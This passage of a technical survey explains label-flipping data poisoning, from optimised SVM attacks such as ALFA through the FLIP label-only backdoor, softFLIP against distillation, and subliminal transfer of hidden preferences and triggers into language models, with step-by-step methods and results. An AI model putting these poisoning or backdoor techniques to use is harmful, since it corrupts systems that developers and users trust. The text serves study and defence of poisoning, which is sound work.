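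Biggio, Nelson and Laskov built the earliest of these attacks on this idea in 2011, in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, which also proposes a correction to the kernel as a defence. Xiao and colleagues set out how the attack generates its candidates:

1. Train a machine on the true labels. For each example, record the weight α_i and the confidence s_i = y_i f(x_i), divided by the largest such value.
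2. Draw a random hyperplane, meaning a random w and b. Let q_i be the same kind of confidence score, calculated with the random hyperplane instead of the trained one.
3. Give each example the score α_i/C − 0.1 s_i − 0.1 q_i.
4. Flip the L examples with the lowest scores, retrain, and measure the error.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a new hyperplane, and keep the set of flips that gave the highest error.

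The first term dominates because α_i/C ranges from 0 to 1, while the other two terms usually contribute about a tenth at most. The attack therefore flips the labels of examples that are not support vectors first, and the other two terms mostly determine the order among those examples.

The attack uses a random hyperplane to coordinate the flips. It favors examples whose true labels match the hyperplane's predictions, so after the flips their labels all contradict those predictions. Together, these examples pull the decision boundary towards the same hyperplane with its predicted classes swapped. Without the hyperplane term, flips on opposite sides could partly cancel out. The attacker doesn't know in advance which direction does the most damage, so he tries many random hyperplanes.

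### Allowing for the retrained classifier

The 2012 attack, ALFA, replaces the random directions with an optimisation. Xiao and colleagues look for a set of labels that the original classifier fits badly but a newly trained classifier can fit well. A classifier that fits such labels must differ greatly from the original. This objective also removes the conflict between the two nested problems, because the attacker and the developer now both minimise the new classifier's loss on the false labels.

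ALFA lets each label be partly flipped, by a fraction between 0 and 1, and alternates between two steps that standard software solves quickly. It finds the best fractions for the current classifier, then holds those fractions fixed and retrains the classifier. This usually settles within 5 to 10 rounds, which takes about three seconds for 300 examples. ALFA then flips the labels with the largest fractions until it has used up the budget.

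The algorithm starts by setting all of the new classifier's losses to zero. Its first round therefore picks the examples that the original classifier gets right with the most confidence, much as a simple "furthest-first" attacker would. Later rounds favour false labels that a single classifier can fit at the same time.

The 2012 experiments compared ALFA with three simpler strategies: random flips, furthest-first and nearest-first. On ten public datasets, the researchers increased the number of flips until the classifier misclassified half of a balanced test set, the error rate of random guessing. The table gives the percentage of labels each strategy had to flip in training sets of 200 examples, averaged over 60 repetitions. The bottom row gives the average across all ten datasets.

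| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest-first | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest-first | RBF: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | 41.5 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| All ten | 41.6 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

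Nearest-first flipping did far worse than random flipping, needing to flip 71% of the labels on average with the linear kernel. The researchers compare it to a careless annotator who mislabels difficult cases. The result suggests that honest mistakes on ambiguous examples harm a support vector machine much less than the same number of malicious flips.

With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed fewer flips than every other strategy on all ten datasets. The paper claims the same for the linear kernel, but its figures don't support that. At this training size, furthest-first beat ALFA on four datasets and tied on one, and random flips beat both on the dna dataset. For linear machines, almost all the benefit of choosing which labels to flip therefore comes from picking confident examples rather than from ALFA's optimisation.

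The very low RBF figures partly reflect high initial error. On three of the datasets, including covtype, the plotted error of the RBF machine starts above 35% with no flips, so the attacker had to raise it by less than 15 percentage points to reach 50%. The figures also depend on the size of the training set. With the RBF kernel on covtype, ALFA needed to flip 1.4% of the labels for 100 examples, 2.2% for 200 and 3.9% for 300. The percentage rose with size on most of the other datasets too, so we can infer little from these experiments about an RBF machine trained on a hundred thousand examples. For the linear kernel, the percentage stayed roughly constant.

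The same paper also ran a two-dimensional test, in which the classifiers were much more accurate before the attack. The attacker flipped 20 of the 100 training labels. With the RBF kernel, ALFA raised the error from 3.2% to 32.4% when a straight line separated the classes, and from 5.1% to 40.8% when a parabola did. Random flips hardly changed the error.

With a large budget, furthest-first sometimes pushed the error above 50%. The researchers consider this a weakness, because a classifier that is wrong more often than chance becomes informative if someone reverses its answers. But the developer would have to notice the problem first, and an attacker who only wants wrong predictions does better with 60% error than with 50%.

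### Three variants from 2015

In 2015 Xiao and colleagues combined the two lines of work and compared several ways of searching for flips.

One variant, ALFA-CR, treats labels as continuous numbers instead of +1 or −1. The attacker can then calculate how a small change in each label would affect the SVM's error, and adjust all the labels in the direction that increases the error. The calculation assumes that a small change doesn't alter which examples are support vectors. This assumption soon fails, so the attack updates the SVM after every step. At intervals it converts the continuous labels into real flips, choosing the labels that have moved furthest from their true values.

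ALFA-tilt generates candidates in the same way as the 2011 attack, but keeps the set of flips that produces the largest angle between the old and new w. It uses this angle as a proxy for the error, which assumes that the data are spread evenly. Real data rarely are, and a boundary can turn a long way through empty space without misclassifying anything.

The third variant, correlated clusters, searches by trial and error. It begins with random single flips and retrains the machine after each one to measure its effect. It then grows the more promising ones into larger sets, one flip at a time, and discards the sets that do the least damage. When a set exceeds the budget, the attack reverses one of its flips. Because the search measures the machine's actual errors, it accounts for interactions between flips, but it requires retraining the machine a great many times.

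The researchers tested all of these on five real datasets, with 500 training examples and 500 test examples each. Unlike in the 2012 experiments, they tuned C and γ for each dataset by cross-validation, which makes this a fairer test of the machines. With 20% of the labels flipped, the optimised attacks raised the error to almost 50%. The error hardly reached 30% with random, nearest-first or furthest-first flips.

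Correlated clusters did the most damage overall, raising the error to almost 50% on two datasets with the RBF kernel, but it also took the most computing time. ALFA and ALFA-tilt matched it on two other datasets in much less time. Furthest-first worked fairly well against the linear kernel but poorly against the RBF kernel. This fits the way the RBF kernel works, since a flipped example far from the boundary mainly affects nearby inputs.

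In a smaller test with 200 artificial points and 20 flips, the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel rose from 2.5% to 21.75%. Kernels with bounded values, such as the RBF kernel, were recommended in earlier theoretical work because they limit how much one strange input can distort the boundary. They don't protect against label flips in the same way, because the attacker changes labels rather than adding strange inputs. A flexible boundary may even make the attack easier, since a few well-placed flips can bend it.

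### Flipping one label at a time

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, describe an attacker who tries flipping each training label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, and measures its loss on a separate validation set. The attacker keeps the flip that increases this loss the most, then repeats the process with the remaining labels until reaching the limit on flips.

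Retraining after every flip accounts for the flips already made, which ranking the labels only once would not. But the attack never reverses a flip, so it can miss a pair of labels that do little harm when flipped separately but a lot when flipped together.

The researchers trained linear classifiers with the hinge loss on 100 examples from each of three datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, the average error rose by a factor of 2.8 for breast cancer diagnosis, 6.0 for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and 4.5 for spam detection. They give no results for random flips or for ALFA, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from the choice of labels. The attack tends to flip examples far from the boundary, so many false labels end up surrounded by correctly labelled examples of the true class. The researchers use this pattern to find the false labels with a nearest-neighbour check.

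The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of labels. Flipping 20 of 100 labels takes 1,810 runs, which is easy with a small linear model, but flipping 600 of 60,000 would take almost 36 million. Attacks on neural networks need a way to choose labels that takes less compute, such as trajectory matching, which compares the individual steps of training runs.

### The same random flips on different models

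The attacks described so far were all tested on support vector machines or similar linear classifiers. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) kept the flips random and varied the model. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (a harder set of clothing pictures in the same format). Each chosen image received a random label from the other nine classes.

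Their three models were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, and a random forest. The logistic regression model is a single output layer trained directly on the pixels, and the random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees. The table gives the percentage of test images each model classified correctly.

| Dataset and model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
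| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

An ideal learner would lose no accuracy here, because evenly spread flips leave the correct label as the most common one for each kind of image. The linear models lost between 5 and 7 percentage points at the highest flip rate, probably because they had 784 pixel values to fit and only about 800 images per class. The random forest lost less than one point throughout. Each of its trees learns from a different random sample, so when a false label misleads some trees, the others can outvote them.

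Khan and Abusaqer used one random seed throughout, so small differences between their results mean little. The support vector machine scored slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of the labels flipped than with 10%, which gives an idea of the noise. They also warn that the forest's result does not show that it is robust to poisoning in general. An attacker could choose flips that many trees would learn, for example by giving a group of similar images the same wrong label, but the experiment didn't test this.

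The comparison shows why a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing the model and how the labels were chosen. With 20% of labels flipped at random, one model lost 7 points and another lost less than 1. In the 2015 experiments, flipping 20% of the labels was enough to make a tuned support vector machine almost useless when the attacker chose them well.

### Rare classes and vulnerable inputs

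Khan and Abusaqer conclude that label flipping, unlike a backdoor, shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. This holds when the flips are spread over every class, but may not when a targeted attacker concentrates them on one class.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives an extreme example from a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 trucks (0.5% of the training set) as cars made the classifier call 95.7% of test trucks cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, and losing a whole class can't lower accuracy by more than that class's share of the test set. A rare class is therefore a convenient target, even when mistakes on it are the most dangerous.

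The result probably also depended on how well the classifier had learned to recognise trucks before the attack, and the evidence suggests it had learned them only weakly. The 48 flips affected about one truck in six, and an ideal learner would still recognise any clear truck at that rate. Quadrupling the flips to 192 didn't raise the success rate. If the classifier had recognised nearly all trucks before the attack, losing that ability should also have lowered accuracy by almost 3 points, unless it improved on other vehicles.

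Individual inputs within a class also differ in how easy they are to attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this for attacks on a single chosen test image. Their attacker makes small changes to training images and leaves the labels correct, so the success rates don't carry over to label flipping. But the study's main question, which targets are vulnerable, also matters to an attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels.

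The researchers first attacked 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They altered 1% of the training images and repeated every attack on eight networks. The average success rate was 79%, but it varied widely across pairs of image and target class. About 59% of the pairs succeeded every time, and about 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

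To predict which images would resist the attack, the researchers trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each image was classified correctly throughout training, a measure they call ergodic prediction accuracy. For planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 94% on the 50 with the lowest. A network's confidence at the end of training could not replace this measure. In one test, the final networks were more than 99.8% confident on average about both groups of images, yet the attack succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other.

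The difference was clearest when the attack altered few training images. For dogs, altering 1% of the images succeeded on nearly every target, easy or hard. Altering 0.1% succeeded on 66% of the easy targets and 26% of the hard ones.

The score works best at the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success of the main attack was only −0.14, although it was −0.51 for another attack. The score predicted poorly on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In tests of two attacks with two target classes each, the images predicted to be easiest to attack were the hardest in three of the four combinations. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class, which they say made the networks' predictions erratic.

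They also propose a measure that depends on the class the attacker wants. Starting from a clean model, they take one gradient step on the target image with the false label, and find the smallest step size that changes the prediction to that class. This is the same calculation as for one flipped label. If only the output layer moves, the step size for moving an input with feature vector h from class s to class t is

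δ = (z_s − z_t) / ((1 + p_s − p_t)‖h‖²)

provided no third class overtakes both. For the spam message with h = (1, 2), a margin of 1 and probabilities of 0.665 and 0.245, this gives about 0.14. A small margin makes a target easier to move, and so does a long feature vector. In the full networks, δ separated easy from hard targets better than the accuracy score did among images with similar scores, though it ranked the classes wrongly in some cases.

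An attacker prefers a target that the model is unsure about. This is consistent with the advice to flip confident examples, because that advice concerns the examples whose labels he flips to reach the target. Those should be examples that will move the boundary a long way or whose features resemble the target's.

### How much the attacker has to know

The attacks of 2012, 2015 and 2018 all assume that the attacker knows every training example, the learning algorithm and its settings. Paudice and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic but defend them as a way to measure the worst case. Xiao and colleagues leave the study of attackers who have limited knowledge of the data to future work.

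Knowledge of the learning algorithm seems easier for an attacker to do without. In *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017), the attacker chooses flips by attacking a substitute model of his own, then uses the same flips against a model he knows nothing about. He repeatedly adjusts the labels in the direction that increases his objective and brings them back within the budget. According to *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (2021), this work extended label attacks from support vector machines to other linear classifiers, including logistic regression, and showed that the flips also worked against unknown models.

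Zhao and colleagues compared five substitute models and found that linear ones worked better than nonlinear ones. This is probably because flips chosen to tilt a straight boundary form a broad, consistent pattern that most learners will pick up, while those chosen to bend one model's curved boundary may rely on details that other models don't share.

The 2012 results support the same conclusion. Furthest-first needs only a rough idea of which examples are easy to classify, and it did about as well as ALFA against linear machines. A spammer doesn't need Google's model to know that an advertisement for counterfeit pills is easy to classify as spam. Knowing the model matters more when its boundary is strongly curved, since ALFA's advantage over furthest-first was largest with the RBF kernel.

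Attacks that alter images appear to depend more than label flipping on exact knowledge of the victim's model. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which targeted attacks lost much of their effect when the attacker had to use a substitute network. Those attacks rely on faint image changes that have to work on the features of the victim's network. A false label reaches the training algorithm unchanged whatever the model is, so label flipping may lose less of its effect, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

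Access to the labels is a harder limit. In these experiments the attacker can flip any label in the training set, so he can always choose the most damaging ones. The webmail spammers could vote only on messages that reached accounts they controlled. If an attacker controls a random tenth of the labels, he controls only about a tenth of the most useful ones. Once he has flipped those, he has to flip less useful ones, and if he flips every label he controls, his attack is no better than random flipping with the same budget. Careful selection therefore helps most when the attacker can reach many more labels than his budget lets him flip, as someone inside a labelling company might.

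## Planting a backdoor through labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training labels. A network usually learns a backdoor by seeing the trigger and the target label together in training. An attacker who controls only the labels cannot arrange this, because the trigger appears nowhere in the training images. Most researchers had therefore believed that a backdoor required changes to both images and labels, and that a model trained on clean images was safe.

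An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only labels because a classifier that has never seen the trigger may still respond to features that resemble it. Suppose the last hidden layer gives every truck a truck-shape feature of 1 and a stripe feature s. Most trucks have s = 0, a few have faint stripes with s = 0.3, and the trigger is a strong stripe pattern that raises s to 3. The attacker relabels the faintly striped trucks as deer. An output layer that gives truck a margin of 1 − 5s over deer fits all these labels, since the margin is 1 for plain trucks and −0.5 for faintly striped ones. For a truck with the trigger, the margin is −14, so the classifier classifies it as a deer with far more confidence than any of the relabelled trucks.

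### Triggers that are already in the images

An earlier attack, *Clean-image Backdoor* (Chen et al., 2023), avoided the problem of the missing trigger by using a particular combination of objects as the trigger. It targeted multi-label classifiers, which list every object in a picture. For example, an attacker might choose training pictures that contain a car, a bicycle and a traffic light, and delete the label "bicycle" from all of them. Because some training pictures already contain the combination, the network can learn the false rule directly. According to Jha and colleagues, the attack can make a classifier miss an object, report one that isn't there, or mistake one object for another.

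The method is much weaker when each image has only one label, because there is no combination of objects to use. The attacker can only pick random images of the source class and give them the target label. Jha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Relabelling 1,000 images of the source class gave an attack success rate of only 16.2%. Relabelling all 5,000 raised it to 94.9%, but clean accuracy fell to about 83%, roughly what one would expect from a network that no longer recognises one of the ten classes, so this is an ordinary targeted attack to which the trigger contributes little.

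Relabeling the images that most resemble the trigger, as the example of the striped trucks suggests, works hardly better than relabeling images at random. When the researchers ranked images by the inner product of their pixels with the trigger pattern and flipped 1,000 labels, the attack succeeded 17.9% of the time. Similarity in pixels is evidently a poor guide to similarity in the features that a network learns.

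### How FLIP chooses its flips

Jha and colleagues call their attack FLIP. The attacker first trains a network with an ordinary backdoor, then looks for labels that would make another network's training follow the same path, instead of guessing which images resemble the trigger. In the main experiments the source class is trucks and the target class is deer.

1. The attacker trains a reference network on the clean dataset plus a copy of every truck image with the trigger added and the label "deer". He saves the network's weights at intervals during training.
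2. He assigns a soft label to every clean training image, and adjusts these labels until a training step on the clean images has nearly the same effect as a step on the backdoored data.
3. He converts the soft labels into ordinary ones. For each image, he subtracts the score of the correct class from the highest score of any wrong class. He flips the m images with the largest differences, each to its highest-scoring wrong class, and leaves the other labels alone.

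In the second stage, the attacker picks a saved set of weights θ_k and takes two training steps from it. A step on a batch that includes triggered images leads to the weights θ_{k+1}. A step on the same batch, with the triggers removed and his soft labels in place of the originals, leads to φ_{k+1}. He then adjusts the soft labels to reduce

‖θ_{k+1} − φ_{k+1}‖² / ‖θ_{k+1} − θ_k‖²

This matching loss measures how far apart the two steps end, relative to the length of the step on the backdoored data. It is 0 if both steps lead to the same weights, and 1 if the soft-label step does not move the weights. Dividing by this length keeps the large steps at the start of training from dominating the result.

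Both steps start from the same weights, so the loss in effect compares two gradients. In the output layer, each image contributes (p_k − y_k)h to the gradient for row k. The attacker cannot change the image's features h or the network's probabilities p, but he controls the label y. The labels determine how much of each clean feature vector goes into each row, so he looks for labels that make the combined contribution of the clean images approximate that of the triggered trucks. The same labels must also approximate the gradients in the earlier layers.

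If the matching loss were zero at every step, a network trained on clean images with the soft labels would become an exact copy of the backdoored one. In practice the match is imperfect, and rounding the labels makes the match worse. The method is fast because the matching loss requires only one training step at a time instead of a whole run. Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker could produce a working set of flips in just under an hour on one graphics processor.

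The reference network needs some training before its gradients are useful. With 1,000 flips, an untrained reference network gave an attack success rate of 12.1%, about the same as random selection. One epoch of training raised this to 85.0%, and 20 epochs raised it to 99.4%.

### Results on three triggers

Jha and colleagues used three triggers. One adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image, another puts a small black-and-white patch in each corner, and the third changes three pixels. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for different numbers of flips, and the clean accuracy before the attack and after 1,500 flips. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so 1,000 flips is 2% of the labels.

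| Dataset, network and trigger | 150 flips | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, wave | 12.4 | 87.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 92.4 → 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, corner patches | 28.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 92.5 → 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, three pixels | 3.3 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 29.9 | 92.6 → 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, wave | 13.1 | 49.0 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 94.1 → 92.2 |
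| CIFAR-10, VGG-19, wave | 2.3 | 21.4 | 48.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 → 90.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32, wave | 8.2 | 45.4 | 82.2 | 95.2 | 79.0 → 76.6 |

The paper's main result comes from using the wave trigger with 1,000 flipped labels on ResNet-32, a small image network. The attack succeeded on 99.4% of truck images containing the trigger, while clean accuracy fell 1.7 percentage points, from 92.38% to 90.68%. The paper reports this drop as 1.8%, which is the relative loss.

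If that whole loss fell on trucks, which make up a tenth of the test set, accuracy on clean trucks would drop by 17 points.

The attack's success depends heavily on the trigger. A three-pixel trigger succeeded only 30% of the time even with 1,500 flipped labels, probably because such a small change has little in common with the natural variation among trucks. The network also matters, since VGG-19, a much larger model, needed more flips than either ResNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the success rate levelled off at about 57%.

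The attacker can use more than one source class. When the researchers designed the flips so that the wave trigger would make the classifier label an image of any other class as a deer, the trigger succeeded 88.9% of the time with 1,000 flips and 95.6% with 1,500.

### What the attacker has to know

FLIP does not require the attacker to know the victim's starting weights or the order of its training batches, and the main results were obtained without either. To allow for this, the researchers combined 50 reference networks with different random starts, but a single network worked nearly as well, with a success rate of 98.0% at 1,000 flipped labels.

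The attack can also work when the attacker guesses the victim's architecture wrongly. With 1,500 flips, labels designed with ResNet-32 reached 98.0% success on ResNet-18, compared with 82.4% for labels designed with ResNet-18 itself. When the victim also used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), success rose to 99.7%. The flips seem to exploit a relationship many networks learn between the trigger and the images, rather than a quirk of one network.

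A more demanding test used a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The victim trained only the classification head on the flipped labels and froze the rest of the network. With 1,500 flips designed on ResNet-32, the attack success rate was 40.2%, and clean accuracy was still 94.3%. This backdoor therefore lies entirely in the output layer. It can work only if the frozen network already gives triggered trucks features that resemble those of the relabelled images.

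Access to the training data matters much more. The researchers gave the attacker a random subset of CIFAR-10 and let the victim train on the full dataset. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent for the wave trigger on ResNet-32.

| Share of the data the attacker has | 500 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.9 | 21.8 |
| 40% | 45.2 | 74.1 |
| 60% | 68.4 | 92.4 |
| 80% | 80.0 | 98.5 |
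| 100% | 87.2 | 99.8 |

With a fifth of the data, 1,500 carefully chosen flips did no better than relabelling 1,500 random trucks from the full dataset, which succeeded 23.0% of the time. One reason may be that the attacker runs out of useful labels, since a fifth of CIFAR-10 contains only about 1,000 trucks and many of the 1,500 flips have to go to other images.

These figures weaken one of the two scenarios that Jha and colleagues use to motivate the attack, in which a group of dishonest crowd workers labels part of a dataset. The group would need to handle around half of the images before the backdoor became reliable. A labelling company that handles the whole dataset is a more realistic attacker.

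### An attempt to reproduce the results

In October 2026, Dey and Islam repeated part of the work in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, as groundwork for a study of defences. They trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels, using FLIP's released truck-to-deer labels. With the wave trigger, the attack success rate averaged 99.73% over three training runs, compared with the published 99.8%. Clean accuracy was 89.47%, compared with the published 89.87%.

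Dey and Islam measured a success rate of 32.4% for the corner-patch trigger, against the published 99.9%, although clean accuracy matched almost exactly. They explain that they put the patch in one corner, whereas the original trigger has a patch in all four. Because the attacks differ and the lower figure comes from a single training run, their result neither confirms nor refutes the original claim.

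Dey and Islam also ran the FLIP procedure themselves on three new pairs of classes with the wave trigger. The attacked networks classified 99.4% of triggered cars as trucks, 94.7% of dogs as cats and 94.4% of cats as dogs. These results are stronger evidence for the method than the truck-to-deer result, because the researchers generated the labels from scratch. The dog figure slightly overstates the attack's effect, since a network trained on correct labels already mistook 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, compared with 0.1% of triggered trucks for deer.

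FLIP may relabel any image as any class, but 1,297 of the 1,500 flips in the truck attack were on trucks, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". Most of the flips are therefore the same kind as in random relabelling, and the attack's advantage comes largely from which trucks the attacker picks.

### Labels from a teacher model

Developers often train a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher, using a method called knowledge distillation. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each training image instead of from human labels. The student's gradient is still p − y, but y is now the teacher's probabilities, so anyone who controls the teacher controls every label.

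An ordinary backdoor does not transfer from a teacher model to a student trained on its labels. When Jha and colleagues distilled a teacher whose backdoor worked 99.8% of the time, the trigger worked on the student only 0.2% of the time. The backdoor changes the teacher's output only on images that contain the trigger, and the student's training set has none, so the student has no examples of the behaviour to learn from. For this reason, some researchers had proposed distillation as a defence against backdoors.

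The defence fails if the attacker designs the labels for the student. In a variant called softFLIP, he skips the rounding stage and supplies the fitted soft labels directly. To make them less conspicuous, he mixes each one with the correct label:

label = α × (correct label) + (1 − α) × (fitted soft label)

On ResNet-18 with the wave trigger, the attack success rate was 98.7% at α = 0, 86.1% at α = 0.8 and 33.6% at α = 0.9. Clean accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.9% over the same range. On ResNet-32, the wave trigger still succeeded 99.0% of the time at α = 0.8, and the corner patches succeeded every time at α = 0.9.

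At α = 0.8, the correct class has at least 80% of the probability in every label, so someone who checked only the most probable class would find no mistakes in the dataset. The attacker can make small, coordinated changes to all 50,000 labels, whereas hard flips concentrate the same kind of influence in about a thousand obvious errors.

The attacker in this experiment chooses labels for images he already knows. This matches the position of someone who runs a labelling service and can return any probabilities he likes. An attacker who instead publishes a teacher's weights must also train the teacher to produce those labels on the victim's images.

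### Learning from unrelated outputs

A student model can also pick up a teacher's behaviour from labels that nobody designed to carry it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one experiment, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls more often than it had before training.

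A language model works as a classifier whose classes are the words and word fragments it can produce next, so each number in the teacher's output acts as a label. None of these labels is false in the usual sense, because a random list has no correct continuation.

Cloud and colleagues showed the same effect in a small image classifier, where it is easier to analyse. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated that experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has 13 logits, ten for the digits in MNIST and three auxiliary ones that correspond to no class. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit logits. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher but is trained without any digits or digit labels. It trains on images of pure noise, only to match the teacher's three auxiliary logits.

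The students nevertheless classified 55.3% of real test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The original experiment also gave over 50%.

The loss depends only on the auxiliary logits, so the gradient for the ten digit rows of the student's output layer is zero and they keep their random starting values. The improvement must come from the hidden layers, which learn features that those random rows classify correctly. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with a similar network. Ordinary training on the auxiliary logits gave 75.2% accuracy, and training only the hidden layers gave 73.1%. With the hidden layers frozen and only the auxiliary rows trained, accuracy stayed at 8.4%, the same as with no training.

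### Why the starting weights matter

The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave the student different random starting weights from the teacher, and accuracy was 9.5%, no better than guessing. A calculation equivalent to theirs, for a single training step, shows why shared starting weights help. Let θ_0 be the shared starting weights, g the gradient of the digit loss at θ_0, and J the matrix of derivatives of the auxiliary logits with respect to the weights.

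- The teacher takes one small step of size ε on the digits, which moves its weights to θ_0 − εg.
- This changes its auxiliary logits by about −εJg.
- The student takes a step of size η to match them, using the squared error, and its weights move by −ηεJᵀJg.
- The student's digit loss therefore changes by about g · (−ηεJᵀJg) = −ηε‖Jg‖².

The last quantity is never positive, so to a first approximation, imitating the auxiliary logits either lowers the student's digit loss or leaves it unchanged. If the two networks start from different weights, g comes from one network and J from the other, so the result is no longer a square and the student's digit loss can just as easily rise.

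The calculation does not guarantee that the pattern lasts over the many steps of real training. Kitkana and Arora measured the angle between the student's actual gradient and the gradient that would teach it digits. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this small shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the auxiliary logits as well as before. The student therefore learned most of what it knew about digits from this weak but consistent component.

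Liminal training, a countermeasure, discourages the student from moving away from its initial outputs early in training. It reduced average accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%, because the student caught up once the penalty faded.

The number of auxiliary logits limits how much information they can carry. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the student's accuracy rose steeply as they added more logits, then levelled off somewhere between five and ten, with a best result of about 83%. Noise images worked better than real digits. Li and colleagues suggest this is because noise exercises more of the hidden layers' features.

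### Backdoors in language models

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is in language models. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on number lists generated by a copy that had a hidden preference for cats. The trained model named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a model trained on lists from an unbiased copy.

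Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that such results depend on the training method. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and learning a small correction to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. They found that preferences passed to the student most strongly at intermediate ranks, and not at all when they trained every weight. The prompt also mattered. After training with Qwen's default opening instruction, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when the same instruction was present, but in only 12.9% when it was absent. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

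Their title is too broad if it covers the digit experiment, which trains whole networks without LoRA. The mechanism there may differ from the one in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to the student learning to add one fixed vector to its internal activations. It also reports that when a digit classifier could learn only such constant shifts, by training its biases alone, accuracy stayed near 10%. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA is responsible there.

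The closest experiment to a label-only backdoor is in *Beyond Owls*, by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026). They trained teacher models to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. The teachers then continued number lists that contained no names and no French. Students trained on these lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the others. The 23.5% is an average across three students, which ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, and the teachers' own rate was 95.5%. The students answered in French almost as often, 20.2% of the time, for names the teachers had not seen in training.

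Three differences may explain why the backdoor transferred in this experiment, when an ordinary backdoored image teacher passed on almost nothing. The students started from the same base model as their teachers, and the researchers kept only the half of the number lists that were most characteristic of the teacher. The students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than its final choice. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the chosen tokens, the equivalent of hard labels, they needed 50 times as many lists, and the success rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training.

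All of their students used LoRA, so the experiments don't answer Nief and colleagues' objection. In the backdoor test, the researchers also restricted LoRA to the model's attention layers, which they acknowledge is not standard practice.

Dubiński and colleagues used a separate task, counting letters, to test whether the student must share the teacher's base model. Training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8% in a student with the same base model. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. An attacker spreading a backdoor this way therefore has to start from the victim's base model, which is easy when that model is public.

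## Flipped preference labels in reward models and language models

Developers train chat models partly on comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. That choice is the label. An attacker flips it by swapping the preferred and rejected answers without changing their text. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows how to find small sets of swaps that steer a simplified model towards a chosen result, and why a large dataset can make this easier. Most of the evidence on full language models is from 2023 and 2024, when swapping 5% of the labels made one model's answers about a third longer.

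### The reward model

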